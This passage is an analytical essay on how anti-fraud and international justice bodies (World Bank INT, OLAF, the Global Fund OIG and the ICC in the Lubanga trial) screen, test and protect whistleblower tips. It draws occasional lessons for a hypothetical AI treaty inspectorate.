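- The World Bank's 65 are external investigations only, and INT also looked into the Bank's own staff and vendors.
- OLAF opened 51 "complementary" investigations in 2025, which run alongside the work of the European Public Prosecutor's Office, and its total presumably includes them.
- The Global Fund counts cases in which a grant recipient's own oversight staff do the investigating and the OIG monitors them. Of its 38 active cases at the end of 2025, 18 were of this type.
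- OIOS reports how many of the year's reports it assigned for investigation. The other three give the number of investigations they opened in the year, some of which will have started from older reports.

Several people may also report the same fraud. If four employees of one contractor report it to INT and INT opens one investigation, the rate of investigations per report is 25%, even though INT rejected none of the reports.

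The year-on-year changes suggest that staffing limits the number of investigations more than the supply of reports does. By Mayer Brown's figures, complaints to the World Bank fell by 14%, from 4,984 to 4,268, although its introduction mentions higher complaint volumes. External investigations rose from 56 to 65. At the Global Fund, complaints fell by 22% but new cases only from 26 to 25. A larger share of complaints therefore became cases, which does not necessarily mean the OIG became more receptive. OLAF opened 230 investigations in 2024 after analysing nearly 1,140 reports (Wahl 2025, *The OLAF Report 2024*). The following year it opened 254 from almost the same number.

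None of these offices has staff to spare. OLAF has lost 110 permanent posts in 15 years. The Global Fund's OIG had filled 52 of its 63 budgeted posts at the end of 2025. OIOS found critical gaps in its investigative staff in 2023, and the General Assembly approved more posts, but hiring restrictions have kept OIOS from filling most of them. The same report could therefore lead to an investigation in one year and be filed without one in another.

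### How many allegations hold up

The Global Fund's OIG closed 27 cases in 2025 and found 14 of them (52%) wholly or partly substantiated. A performance table in the same annual report gives slightly different numbers, with 27 cases opened and 29 closed, but both versions show 38 cases open at the end of the year.

In eight of the 14 substantiated cases, the organisations that received the Fund's money ran the investigation under the OIG's supervision. This saves the OIG time, and the organisation's staff may know the suppliers and paperwork better than the OIG does. But an organisation investigating itself has some reason to blame one dishonest employee.

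The OIG had aimed for 70%. It attributes the shortfall to cases it accepted before it improved its screening. This is plausible, since most of the cases it closed dated from earlier years. If the explanation is right, the rate should rise as the backlog clears. The OIG has kept the same target for 2026.

A target like this can also do harm, because the easiest way to meet it is to open only cases where documents already prove most of the allegation. A report against a minister that rests on one frightened witness would pull the average down, and an office that cared about its average would be tempted to find the report unverifiable. An AI inspectorate should be wary of copying the target, because the report it most needs to pursue might be one it has little chance of proving.

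The 52% also gives almost no information about the complaints that the OIG screened out. Two of the 25 cases it opened in 2025 came from its own review of risks in the Fund's grants, so at most 23 came from complaints and other outside information. That leaves roughly 390 complaints with no case of their own. The substantiation rate would be 52% whether one in ten of these was true or one in a hundred. At one in ten, they would contain about 39 real instances of wrongdoing, nearly three times as many as the OIG substantiated, and at one in a hundred they would contain about four.

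A body could estimate how often it wrongly rejects reports by investigating a random sample of those it rejected, though the estimate would cover only the reports it could check. This would take investigators' time from more promising cases, so an understaffed office might not want to do it.

OLAF issued slightly more recommendations in 2025 than it concluded investigations, but those totals don't show how many investigations found something. One investigation can produce several recommendations, for instance to recover the money, discipline an official and prosecute a contractor, while another produces none.

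At the World Bank, the Office of Suspension and Debarment reviews INT's conclusions. In the 2025 financial year it reviewed 20 cases and sent several matters back to INT because the evidence was insufficient. Of the cases and settlements before the office, 64% involved fraud and 28% corruption (a case can involve both). Corruption may be rarer than fraud in the Bank's projects, but it is also harder to prove. An investigator who suspects that a bidder forged a certificate of experience can ask the supposed client whether the job took place, whereas a cash bribe may leave no document and no witness who wasn't involved.

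### How long a reporter waits

The Global Fund's OIG took 50 days on average to screen a complaint in 2025, within its target of 60. Cases that ended without a published report took a further 14.8 months on average, down from averages of 15.7 and 22.1 months in earlier years. Cases that led to an investigation report took 33 months, against a target of 20. The OIG attributes the delay to complicated cases, inquiries that widened, and long exchanges with the Fund's management before publication.

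OIOS cut its average time to complete an investigation by almost four months, to 11.4 months, despite a shortage of investigators. OLAF had 414 investigations under way in 2025, about two years' work at the rate it closed them that year.

These delays affect the source as well as the accused. The storekeeper who reported the missing malaria tests might wait three years for a published finding while the supplier kept coming to the clinic. The storekeeper may not know whether anyone is investigating. If he asks too often, or asks the wrong person, he reveals that he was the source.

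### Anonymous reports, mistakes and lies

Investigators have long worried that anonymous reports are less reliable than named ones. The annual counts don't show whether this is true, because the bodies don't sort reports by whether they are anonymous. OLAF sorts them by whether the source is public or private, OIOS by what it did with them, and the Global Fund by whether they came from whistleblowers, its own Secretariat, grant recipients or the local partners who check on grants.

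Even if a body published separate rates for named and anonymous reports, a gap between them would not prove that anonymous reporters make more things up. Suppose it substantiated 50% of the named reports it investigated and 30% of the anonymous ones. Some of the anonymous reports will have failed because investigators could not ask the writer follow-up questions, such as where the second set of accounts was. Others may have been hard to prove for the same reason that the writer wanted to be anonymous. If the accused runs the department, they probably also control its records and can frighten other witnesses.

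Strict screening can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. If a body screens anonymous reports more strictly than named ones, as OLAF did before 2010, it investigates only the strongest anonymous reports. Those may well prove true more often than the named reports it investigates, even if anonymous reports as a group are less reliable.

A two-way anonymous channel would allow a better test. A body could take similar kinds of allegation and compare how often they proved true when reporters gave their names and when anonymous reporters answered investigators' questions. If the rates were about equal, the main problem with anonymous reports would be the missing answers. Some doubt would remain, because a liar may be less likely to log back in to answer questions.

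A report can also be false without being malicious. A nurse who sees boxes of medicine leave a clinic at night may report a theft when the ministry was only moving stock to another town. She is wrong, but she has done what the Global Fund asks people to do. A malicious reporter knows the story is false and wants to hurt somebody. Some people also report a rival out of spite and happen to be right.

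In 2025 OLAF noticed a significant increase in information from private sources, mainly about customs, value added tax and online trade. The claims were often detailed and substantiated. Some presumably came from companies that would gain if OLAF caught a competitor. Investigators should consider that motive when weighing a company's word, but it matters little if the company has sent shipping records that OLAF can check against customs data.

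The share of reports that are malicious is hard to estimate. Of the Global Fund's closed cases for 2025, the OIG did not substantiate 13. Even if all 13 were based on lies, they would make up less than half of the total. The true share is probably far lower, because the 13 must also include honest mistakes and true allegations that nobody could prove. If every body adopted the World Bank's distinction between "unfounded" and "unsubstantiated" and published how many closed cases had no basis in fact, outsiders would know the maximum number that could have been invented. That figure would not cover screened-out reports, and a crude lie is more likely to be screened out than investigated.

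### When reports stop coming

Complaints to the Global Fund's OIG rose every year from 207 in 2020 to 531 in 2024, then fell to 416 in 2025. The drop began in March, and the OIG thinks that year's funding disruptions across global health probably caused it. The OIG saw a similar fall early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

The OIG had less contact with people in the countries it covers. It paused its country audits early in 2025 so that local organisations could focus on keeping services running, and it held four awareness-raising events instead of the planned ten. Complaints dropped notably in four countries that usually send a large share of them. Whistleblowers and the Fund's Secretariat sent fewer complaints, which the OIG links to reduced engagement with countries. Grant recipients and local assurance partners sent about as many as before.

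That pattern fits the OIG's explanation better than it fits a decline in fraud. If there had been less wrongdoing, every group would probably have reported less. Instead, organisations with a duty to report kept reporting, while people who came forward by choice did so less often. One year's figures are not enough to be sure, and a smaller budget does leave less to steal. But a body that takes falling complaints as good news may have lost touch with its sources without noticing.

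A duty to report does not guarantee that reports arrive. In Ghana, two recipients of Global Fund grants investigated allegations of sexual exploitation, abuse and harassment themselves and did not tell the Fund, although its rules required them to. Those allegations were missing from the OIG's figures until the OIG learned of them, and the Fund could not check whether the victims had received proper support.

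The OIG wants to depend less on whistleblowers in the long term and find more wrongdoing itself. In 2025 it tried out a Proactive Integrity Review. Its staff analysed risks across the Fund's grants, examined how recipients bought goods and services at each stage, and opened two investigations as a result. A case that starts this way has no source to expose, at least at first, and can start in places where people are too frightened to send a report.

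The method suits fraud that leaves a trail in documents. In Tanzania, a grant recipient rigged the choice of local partners, and a contract worth more than US$4 million went ahead despite low evaluation scores. The Fund's own country team raised the alarm, but someone comparing scores with contract awards might have noticed it too. Comparing scores would not have exposed the official who demanded sexual favours. An AI inspectorate might notice from electricity use that a developer was running more chips than it had declared, but it would still need insiders to tell it that a test result was missing.

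For 2026 the OIG plans three more proactive reviews and estimates that it will pursue 18 high-impact cases that begin with an allegation.

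## Testing a tip while keeping its source secret

An investigator who takes on a tip usually looks first for evidence that would exist even if nobody had written in. In the case of the missing malaria tests, the invoice and the stock cards can prove the overbilling, so the storekeeper never has to sign a statement and the supplier may never learn of the tip. Lawyers call this corroboration, meaning support from something other than the reporter's word. Two colleagues who have heard the same rumour do not corroborate each other.

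The Supervisory Committee of OLAF tells people that they do not need to gather evidence before they write, because that is OLAF's job. This is sensible, since a storekeeper who photographs stock cards after hours takes a risk that an auditor does not. But it also means that OLAF may start with only an assertion.

### Asking questions without pointing at the reporter

If an auditor asks the clinic for that one invoice, the supplier will wonder who mentioned it. The auditor could ask instead for a year of invoices from every supplier to a dozen clinics, or start with the supplier's own books. The World Bank's audit clauses would allow something similar. This takes longer, and the auditor has to go through many documents unrelated to the tip.

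A pretext takes less work than a wider audit. The investigator says the visit is a routine check and goes straight to the file that matters. But if the case reaches a hearing, the accused may ask why the investigator picked that clinic that week, and an honest answer would reveal the tip. A wider audit holds up better because the auditors really are checking everyone. The Global Fund's proactive reviews could provide this kind of cover. An AI inspectorate that heard about a split training run could likewise ask several developers for a quarter's records of large computing jobs, if its treaty let it ask without giving a reason.

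As few people as possible should know the source's name. The first regulation on OLAF's investigations, from 1999, allowed OLAF to share information from internal investigations only with people in the EU institutions or member states "whose functions require them to know" (quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tillack v. Belgium*, 2007). The 2013 regulation that replaced it keeps such information under professional secrecy. An investigator can go further by storing the name separately and using a number in the working file, so that the colleague who analyses the invoices never sees the name.

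### What the accused may see

The European Union's regulation requires OLAF to look for evidence both for and against the person under investigation. Before OLAF draws up conclusions that name someone, it must normally invite that person to comment on the facts that concern them. The invitation summarises those facts, and OLAF can write the summary without saying who reported them. OLAF can also postpone the invitation to keep an investigation confidential. A 2020 amendment created a Controller of procedural guarantees, who handles complaints from people who think OLAF has broken these rules. Once a case reaches a national court, what the defence receives depends on that country's law.

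The World Bank shows the accused more because its own officials impose the penalty. Its *Bank Procedure* (2023) on sanctions requires INT to send its accusations and evidence to the Bank's Suspension and Debarment Officer, along with anything it has that would tend to clear the accused firm or make its conduct less serious. If the officer finds the evidence sufficient, the firm receives INT's statement and can contest it.

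INT can ask the officer to withhold particular evidence from the firm for one of three reasons:

- Revealing it might endanger a person's life, health, safety or well-being. Data privacy can count here if it outweighs the case for disclosure.
- Revealing it would break a promise to a participant in the Voluntary Disclosure Program.
- The Bank's staff rules forbid it.

In every case INT must also show that the firm could still mount "a meaningful response" without the withheld evidence. The firm does not see INT's request, but it learns from the notice of proceedings that the officer has withheld something. That alone may lead a guilty manager to wonder who has talked. If the officer refuses the request, INT can redact or withdraw the evidence, or drop the accusation. A refusal therefore never forces INT to expose a source, though INT may lose the case.

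The requirement of a meaningful response works well when other evidence strongly supports the tip. INT could withhold the storekeeper's email and rely on the invoices, and the supplier could respond to them. If the only evidence is a driver who saw his boss hand over an envelope of cash, the firm can hardly defend itself without knowing the date and place, and those details may identify the driver.

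INT can withhold more at an early stage. Before it finishes an investigation, it can ask the officer to suspend a firm from new contracts for six months, and the officer can extend the suspension. At that stage, INT can withhold material if disclosing it would seriously harm the investigation and the firm can still respond meaningfully without it. The firm has 30 days to object. Criminal courts allow less secrecy about evidence, as the ICC's disputes over disclosure show, and INT's most famous case went to a criminal court.

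### The Padma Bridge case

The World Bank had committed a credit of $1.2 billion to the Padma Bridge in Bangladesh, a project of about $2.9 billion. Bangladesh shortlisted five companies, including the Canadian engineering firm SNC-Lavalin, for a $50 million contract to supervise the construction. Four people emailed INT with allegations of corruption around this contract, and in March 2011 an INT investigator took the allegations to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

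The Bank must have known the names of some of the four informants, although the press often calls them anonymous. It deleted informants' names from the material it gave the police, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Canada's Supreme Court Hands Corruption Fighters a Victory Worth Savoring* (2016). Canadian defendants are entitled to copies of documents the police relied on, and the Bank had prepared for that. It also told the police what it knew about the informants and why they wanted to stay anonymous.

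On 24 May 2011 an RCMP sergeant swore an affidavit that relied heavily on the tips, and a judge authorised wiretaps. Prosecutors later charged senior SNC-Lavalin executive Kevin Wallace and others with bribing foreign officials.

The defence wanted to show that the police had lacked grounds for the wiretaps. The sergeant had lost his emails to what he called a "computer problem", so the defendants turned to the Bank, as Canadian Lawyer's *SCC strikes down subpoena of World Bank employees* (2016) reported. In 2014 the trial judge ordered two senior INT investigators to appear in court and produce documents. The Bank appealed, arguing that if Canada could force it to open its files, other countries might do the same in order to persecute tipsters, according to The Daily Star's *Padma bridge case*.

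In *World Bank Group v. Wallace et al* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously set the order aside on two grounds. The first was immunity. Canada had agreed by treaty that the Bank's archives were "inviolable", and the court read this to cover all of the Bank's stored documents, including current ones. The Bank could not lose that protection by voluntarily sharing some information. Its staff had a separate immunity, which only the Bank could waive, and only expressly. But the archives' protection does not cover copies that the Bank sends to outsiders. The Bank can therefore keep a source's name secret in its own files, but anything it gives the police may reach the accused. The defendants in this case received every report and document that the Bank had given the RCMP, several hundred pages.

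The second ground would have defeated the request even if the Bank had no immunity. In Canada, an accused person who challenges a wiretap has to show that the officer who requested it knew, or ought to have known, that the affidavit was wrong. The Bank's files might show whether the bribery allegations were true, but they were unlikely to show what the sergeant knew. The court also thought it was reasonable for him to rely on INT, because the Bank was a reputable organisation, it had not hidden inconvenient facts, and an INT investigator with 20 years of law enforcement experience had checked the first affidavit.

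The judges opened their decision by praising this kind of cooperation. They wrote that when international financial organisations pass informants' information to police, "they help achieve what neither could do on their own." The World Bank's *Beyond Ottawa* (2016) reproduces the passage.

### Why the judge threw out the wiretaps

Nine months later, in January 2017, the prosecution failed when Justice Ian Nordheimer of the Ontario Superior Court excluded the wiretaps from the trial. He asked whether the tips were compelling, credible and corroborated. Under this test, from an earlier Supreme Court case, strength on one point can make up for weakness on another, but he found that the tips fell seriously short on all three.

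*Police Powers Newsletter 2017-3* (Fuerst, Fairburn and Fenton, 2017) describes what the police knew about the four tipsters. None had given information to the RCMP or INT before, and the fourth's information was too vague to matter. The police never spoke to the first and third, and knew nothing about their motives or whether they had criminal records. The second was a competing bidder who admitted to his own corrupt efforts to win the contract, and an officer spoke to him only by telephone. Most or all of what the first three reported was secondhand, and the RCMP did not question the people they named as having direct knowledge. Fenton is probably the Scott Fenton who represented Wallace at the Supreme Court, but his co-authors were judges, and the White Collar Post's *Corruption Prosecution Collapses After Wiretap Evidence Excluded* gives much the same account.

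One passage in the sergeant's affidavit counted heavily against the police. The second tipster said the deal had been made at a meeting in Dubai, which he had heard from someone who had heard it from a foreign official. After this claim, the sergeant listed the dates on which the suspects had returned to Canada through Toronto airport, though those dates did not show where anyone had been. The next paragraph reported the tipster's belief that Wallace "would definitely be" the SNC-Lavalin official at the meeting, so a reader would naturally conclude that Wallace had flown to Dubai.

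The sergeant asked the border agency for its more detailed travel records on the day the judge authorised the first wiretap, and they arrived in early June. They did not show that Wallace had ever been in Dubai. The police then renewed the wiretaps twice without telling the judge this.

Nordheimer held that the affidavit was written in a way that misled its reader into believing something the sergeant did not know to be true. He also found that the police had not shown they needed wiretaps to investigate. He called the tips "nothing more than speculation, gossip, and rumour". Without the recordings, the prosecution called no evidence, and on 10 February 2017 the court acquitted Wallace and his two remaining co-defendants.

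His finding doesn't necessarily contradict the Supreme Court's view that the sergeant had reasonably relied on INT. The Supreme Court was deciding whether the defendants could see the Bank's files, while Nordheimer had to decide whether the tips justified listening to private calls. A police officer can reasonably trust the Bank to pass on an email accurately even if the email contains third-hand gossip. Before Nordheimer's ruling, the Global Anticorruption Blog had credited the sergeant with checking the Bank's information in other ways, but Nordheimer found no independent investigation of the allegations.

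In Bangladesh, many people took the acquittals as proof that there was no corruption. Scroll.in objected that the phrase about gossip and rumour applied only to the emails that started the inquiries, not to the evidence the police and the Bank collected later. Nordheimer said he had not read what the wiretaps recorded, according to *Canada court finds no proof of Padma Bridge bribery conspiracy*. The Bank had cancelled its credit in June 2012, saying that various sources corroborated its evidence of a conspiracy. No Canadian court tested that claim, so the acquittals reveal little about whether anyone planned a bribe.

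### How secrecy got in the way of proof

A tip is more convincing if the writer explains how he knows. "I was in the room when they agreed the percentage" is far stronger than "people say there was a percentage", but it is also easier to trace. The Bank deleted names, and other details that could compromise its investigation, because it knew the defendants would see the documents. The deletions also made it harder for the police to judge whether a tipster had a grudge or was well placed to know. Questioning the people the tipsters had named would have been the obvious next step, but it could have warned the suspects and exposed the tipsters.

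But secrecy explains only part of the failure. Nordheimer considered edited and unedited versions of the affidavit, and neither gave sufficient grounds. The travel records involved no source, so the police could have waited for them without endangering anyone. They could also have told the judge about the records before the renewals.

Two other Canadian cases from 2017 suggest how to test a tip better. In *R. v. Henareh*, an unknown tipster told police in British Columbia that a man was importing opium from Iran. An officer looked around the man's flat and found none. About a month later, border officers searched packages sent to him from Iran and found roughly 18 kilograms of opium in samovars. Police then watched him and a second man move the packages, and the appeal court upheld the second man's arrest. Fuerst and colleagues do not report that anyone needed to learn who the tipster was.

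Law Times' *Challenge to validity of search warrants was dismissed* summarises *R. v. Thompson*, an Ontario case in which police had investigated to corroborate an informant's tip. The accused asked for more information, but the judge refused because it could identify the informant. The accused instead received a judicial summary of the nature of the deleted material, which the courts considered enough for him to challenge the informant's credibility. This is close to the World Bank's requirement of a meaningful response, except that the summary gives the accused a substitute for the material he cannot see.

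A tip about bribery is harder to test than one about smuggling. Investigators would have to look for traces such as changed bid scores and unexplained consultancy fees or trips, and accept that some tips will never be strong enough to justify a wiretap.

### The Tillack affair

The Bank was trying to protect its sources in the Padma case, whereas OLAF's worst episode of this kind began when it tried to identify a source.

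Hans Martin Tillack covered the EU from Brussels for the German magazine *Stern*. In February and March 2002 he published two articles, based on confidential OLAF documents, about a European civil servant's allegations of irregularities and OLAF's investigation of them. A rumour spread within OLAF that he had paid an official 8,000 euros, or possibly 8,000 German marks, for the information. On 12 March, five days after the second article, OLAF opened an internal investigation to find the leaker. It then announced that somebody might have been paid.

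OLAF had good reason to worry about a leak, because people who report fraud rely on it to keep its files confidential, and an official who sells a document might also sell an informant's name. But the bribery allegation needed testing like any other tip, and within weeks OLAF's Supervisory Committee asked whether there was serious evidence for it. OLAF told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that the suspicion came from reliable sources, including members of the European Parliament. The Ombudsman later concluded that those members had probably never said so. Another journalist had spread the rumour, and OLAF's director-general had not checked it with the members.

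In November 2003 the Ombudsman criticised OLAF for alleging bribery without a sufficient factual basis. In February 2004 OLAF nevertheless sent the case to prosecutors in Belgium and Germany. On 19 March Belgian police searched Tillack's home and office and took sixteen crates of papers, two boxes of files, two computers, four mobile phones and a metal cabinet. They made no inventory, and according to Tillack they mislaid one crate for more than seven months.

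The Belgian government defended the searches before the European Court of Human Rights partly by citing OLAF's reputation. It said the investigating judge had every reason to take seriously a complaint from a respected anti-corruption agency that had already done its own inquiry. The RCMP had likewise relied on the World Bank's reputation. In both cases, a national authority treated the reputation of the body that passed on an allegation as a partial substitute for checking the allegation.

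On 27 November 2007 the court ruled unanimously that Belgium had violated Tillack's freedom of expression. The searches were meant to reveal his source, and "vague, unsubstantiated rumours" could not justify them. The court added that journalists' right to protect sources does not depend on whether the source acted lawfully. It awarded him €10,000 in damages and €30,000 in costs.

Belgium had to pay damages over a search that OLAF had prompted. The EU's own courts had refused Tillack's request to annul OLAF's complaint, because national authorities were not legally bound to act on it. Neither Belgium nor Germany ever charged him, and OLAF's internal investigation failed to identify the leaker.

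## Intermediaries and hidden sources in the ICC's Lubanga trial

The ICC's first trial stopped in 2008 because the Prosecutor's office withheld a collection of documents from the defence, and again in 2010 because it withheld a man's name. In both cases, the judges thought the defence should have the information.

Thomas Lubanga Dyilo led a militia in Ituri, a region of eastern Congo. Prosecutors charged him with recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting between September 2002 and August 2003. Because the charges did not cover older recruits, a difference of a year or two in a witness's age could decide whether his account proved a crime. Many of the young people who said they had served in the militia had met investigators through intermediaries.

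### Why the investigators needed local help

The judges later called Bernard Lavigne, who had led the investigation team, and Nicolas Sebire, one of its investigators, to explain how they had worked. The ICC's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012) sets out their evidence at length.

The team first went to Bunia, Ituri's main town, in September 2004, when militias were still in some neighbourhoods. On his first visit Lavigne heard gunfire every evening. The court had no fully working office there until 2006 and the UN would not lend it rooms, so the team interviewed people in churches, libraries, schools and rented houses. Residents assumed any foreigner worked for the court, and a witness seen with one risked abduction or assault. The investigators therefore did not normally contact witnesses' families, and they did not ask schools for records that might have shown how old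 the children were.

Local human rights activists could talk to villagers without attracting attention. At the start of the investigation, some of them offered the names of possible witnesses, and the team began to use them as intermediaries. An intermediary would collect a witness from home, arrange the meeting so that nobody saw the witness with investigators, and afterwards pass on news of illness or threats. One man, whom the court called intermediary 143 to hide his name, also supplied birth certificates and obtained guardians' consent for X-rays, presumably to help estimate the children's ages.

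The team had no formal procedure for choosing intermediaries. Most received only their expenses, but three, including 143 and a man known as 316, eventually signed paid contracts. Lavigne said intermediaries could not attend interviews and were not supposed to know what the investigators were looking for. But many followed the court's work online, and Lavigne thought 143 knew the team wanted children who had been under 15.

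Some witnesses also had reasons to invent a story. People in Bunia had learned that the court might relocate a threatened witness, and a few saw this as a way to get free housing. UN agencies had heard that some people were lying about their past to join a programme that helped former child soldiers return to civilian life.

### Documents the judges could not read

Article 54(3)(e) of the Rome Statute lets the Prosecutor accept information on condition that he keeps it confidential and uses it only to find new evidence. For example, a UN field report might lead investigators to a villager willing to testify, and the report would never appear in court. But such a promise does not release the Prosecutor from his duty to disclose evidence that helps the accused.

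The Prosecutor had obtained documents from the UN and non-governmental organisations on these terms, and some of the documents might have helped Lubanga. Trial Chamber I halted the case on 13 June 2008 in its *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008). The judges could not settle the matter by reading the documents themselves, because the prosecution had not promised to show them everything. It had only raised the possibility of giving them "incomplete and insufficient materials" at some stage. *The ICC Stays Lubanga's Prosecution* (2008), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, quotes the judges on this point and calls the Prosecutor's use of Article 54 "woefully overbroad".

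That criticism seems fair. The article is meant for gathering leads, and a prosecutor who uses it to collect much of his file is likely to find something the defence needs. The UN also had reasons to insist on secrecy, since its peacekeepers were working among the militias that its reports described.

On 2 July the judges ordered Lubanga's release, but they suspended the order while the Prosecutor appealed. In September they refused to lift the stay of proceedings. According to International Law Observer's *Trial Chamber Maintains Stay of Proceedings in Lubanga Case*, the dispute concerned about 200 documents. Some of the non-governmental organisations seemed unable to help with disclosure, and it was unclear whether the UN would allow enough disclosure. The UN's chief lawyer had repeatedly refused consent, according to African Arguments' *Thoughts on ICC-UN Cooperation*.

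However, the judges also said they would be satisfied if they and the appeals judges could see every document, without deletions, for the whole trial. The trial judges would then decide which documents the defence needed and whether a substitute such as a summary would do. The trial opened in 2009, so the Prosecutor and his sources had presumably accepted something close to these terms.

An AI inspectorate could face the same problem if a government gave it satellite images or intercepted messages about a hidden data centre and forbade it to show them to anyone. The inspectorate could use the material to decide where to look, but if it then accused a developer, the developer would ask what else the file contained. It would be safer for the inspectorate and the government to agree from the outset that an independent judge may read the whole file.

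### The name of intermediary 143

During the trial, several witnesses gave evidence suggesting that intermediaries 316 and 321 had persuaded people to lie. Intermediary 143 also came under scrutiny. He had been the first contact for 22 potential witnesses, five of whom testified for the prosecution. The judges decided that the defence needed his name to investigate properly, and that Lubanga could not have a fair trial without it.

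The judges tried to limit the danger of disclosing the name. As the ICC later described it, their July 2010 order required prosecutors to give the name only to Lubanga's lawyer, her assistants in the courtroom and one person who helped the defence in Congo. None of them could pass it on or use it to investigate until the judges allowed it.

The prosecution still refused to reveal 143's identity. According to Human Rights Watch, it argued that doing so before protective measures were in place might put his life at risk. *The Lubanga Trial is stayed, the slapstick comedy continues* (Jacobs, 2010) reports that the judges saw no security risk in such a limited disclosure and that the court's own Victims and Witnesses Unit agreed. On 8 July the judges halted the trial again because, according to the ICC's *Trial Chamber I orders stay of proceedings* (2010), a fair trial was no longer possible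 if the prosecution did not carry out their orders.

The prosecution reasonably feared for intermediary 143's safety, since people in Bunia who helped the court could be harmed. But it had employed him under contract since June 2005, which gave it five years to plan for the defence asking who he was. Unlike World Bank investigators, it could not easily withdraw the evidence instead of identifying him, because the witnesses he had found had already testified.

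On 15 July the judges ordered Lubanga's release for the second time, and the Prosecutor announced an appeal the next day. On 13 September the prosecution offered the defence the name, according to Hayes (2010). The offer did not satisfy the judges, who pointed out on 24 September that prosecutors had still not said whether they would obey future orders that they thought conflicted with their other duties, as reported in International Justice Monitor's *Lubanga Trial Judges Reject Prosecutor’s Bid To Interview Witnesses*. This second concern was arguably more serious, because the judges could not guarantee the accused a fair trial if the prosecution could choose which orders to follow.

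The trial was running again by 9 November 2010, when intermediary 316 began four days of testimony.

### What the judges concluded about the intermediaries

In the judgment of 14 March 2012, the judges set aside the accounts of nine people who said they had been child soldiers. Prosecutors had chosen these nine at an early stage to illustrate how the militia recruited and used children. The judges thought some of them had probably served in an armed group, but the prosecution had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that they were under 15 at the time or that they had served in Lubanga's militia during the period covered by the charges.

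Intermediary 143 had introduced four of the nine. One of them, witness P-0007, told the court he was born in 1987. Electoral records gave 1986, and a birth certificate supplied by the intermediary gave 1990. Only the certificate made him younger than 15 in early 2003, when he said his military training began. Another, P-0011, told the court his mother was dead, but in an interview in January 2010, after he had testified, he indicated that she knew about his testimony. A close relative testified that P-0011 had never been a soldier. Before his first interview in 2005, he had written on his jeans the names of places he was going to mention, and he gave the judges a confused explanation of why.

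The judges considered that any one of these witnesses might have been traumatised, forgetful or unsure of his age. But all four accounts were unreliable, and all four witnesses had come through intermediary 143. The judges thought it likely that he had "persuaded, encouraged or assisted some or all of them to give false testimony". They inferred this from the pattern and acknowledged other possible explanations, so their finding does not prove that he coached anyone.

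The evidence against 316 was more direct. A man the court called D-0016 had told investigators in 2005 that he had served in Lubanga's militia. He later testified for the defence that he had never been a soldier and that 316 had persuaded him to lie. By his account, they rehearsed the story on the way to interviews in Kampala, Uganda, and 316 gave him the answers each morning before he left. In return, he said, he got drinks, a little money and a promise that he would go to "the country of the white people". He also said 316 had forged a threatening letter to help him leave Bunia.

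The judges were wary of D-0016, who admitted lying for money. They believed him on the main point because his account was broadly consistent and other evidence supported it. For example, 316 denied introducing D-0016 to the investigators, but Sebire testified that 316 had. D-0016 had also used a notebook of place names in his Kampala interviews. Sebire had found him hard to follow but had not suspected that his account was rehearsed.

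Intermediary 316 told prosecutors that rebels had murdered his assistant and the assistant's family. He repeated the claim in court, although the prosecution had established that the assistant was alive. The judges found strong reasons to conclude that Intermediary 316 had persuaded witnesses to lie about having been child soldiers.

Years earlier, prosecutors had received a warning about 316. In late 2005, he reported that a Congolese intelligence service had questioned three children who were potential witnesses and that the children felt threatened. Investigators found that nobody had harassed them. When they questioned 316 and 143 about it, their accounts differed so much that the credibility of both was doubted in an internal report of February 2006. The investigators decided to stop using 316 to make first contact with former child soldiers. But Lavigne's superior wanted to keep both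 intermediaries, and 316 worked for the prosecution until 2008. Sebire did not reassess the witnesses whom 316 had already introduced, beyond the usual checks.

The prosecution also knew that 316 worked for Congo's intelligence service. Lavigne and Sebire saw advantages in this because he knew the militias and was used to secrecy. The judges were concerned because the Congolese government had asked the court to investigate and was likely to be hostile to Lubanga. They thought such a person could give prosecutors information to check but should not join the prosecution team. An AI inspectorate would need a similar rule if one state's intelligence officers offered to introduce it to engineers in a rival state.

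The judges found a "real possibility" that intermediary 321 had encouraged and assisted witnesses to give false evidence. He began working for the prosecution in January 2007, arranging meetings with children, and prosecutors asked him to give the children money after their interviews. According to *Intermediaries in Lubanga Case Could Face Charges of “Offence”* (2012), he told children that they would receive money and that an organisation would help them go to school and learn a trade. Children who believed this had a reason to tell investigators what they thought would please them.

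The judges found too little evidence against a fourth intermediary, P-0031, who also testified at the trial. He had dealt with many witnesses whose evidence the judges rejected, but none of the alleged former child soldiers he had dealt with said he had influenced them.

The judges called the prosecution negligent for handing part of its investigation to intermediaries and failing to check their witnesses properly. They also sent their findings about intermediaries 143, 316 and 321 to the Prosecutor, because all three might have committed offences against the administration of justice. Under the court's rules, the prosecution is responsible for investigating such offences. The judges warned the Prosecutor to avoid a conflict of interest, which was a real danger because the suspects had worked for his office.

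### Why Lubanga was still convicted

The defence argued that the intermediaries had tainted the whole prosecution case and asked for a permanent halt to the trial. The judges refused because they thought this would be disproportionate. They reasoned that the intermediaries were only one part of a wider case and that the court could examine their effect on each witness. This approach allowed the judges to convict Lubanga in the same judgment that rejected nine prosecution witnesses.

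The judges accepted the evidence of P-0038, a former soldier who was over 15 when he joined the militia, even though he may have come to the investigators through intermediary 316. They also relied on P-0010's evidence about certain videos, although she was one of the nine witnesses whose accounts of their own recruitment they had set aside. They assessed other witnesses' evidence on the ages of recruits and examined documents such as logbooks from a demobilisation centre, a log of radio messages, and a letter from the militia's education secretary to one of its commanders. Intermediaries cannot coach documents as they can witnesses, but someone still has to establish who kept a logbook and whether the ages in it are right.

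The false accounts still did substantial harm. The judges spent a considerable part of the trial investigating them, at significant expense to the court. Most of the judges also withdrew the right of several rejected witnesses to take part as victims. Some of these young people may really have been child soldiers. The judges said that the witnesses' youth and likely exposure to war made them vulnerable to manipulation, and that poor supervision had left the intermediaries free to take advantage of them.

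### The court's rules for intermediaries

The court was drafting rules on intermediaries before it reached a verdict. In December 2011 the Open Society Justice Initiative (2011), a legal advocacy group, urged member states to adopt the draft as soon as possible and to appoint someone to follow the issue. The final version, the ICC's *Guidelines Governing the Relations between the Court and Intermediaries* (2014), took effect on 17 March 2014. Its topics include what intermediaries do and how the court should identify and select them. The court also published a code of conduct and a model contract. According to the ICC, the guidelines are meant to protect the integrity of the judicial process "to the maximum extent possible", guide staff, and make the arrangements clear to outsiders.

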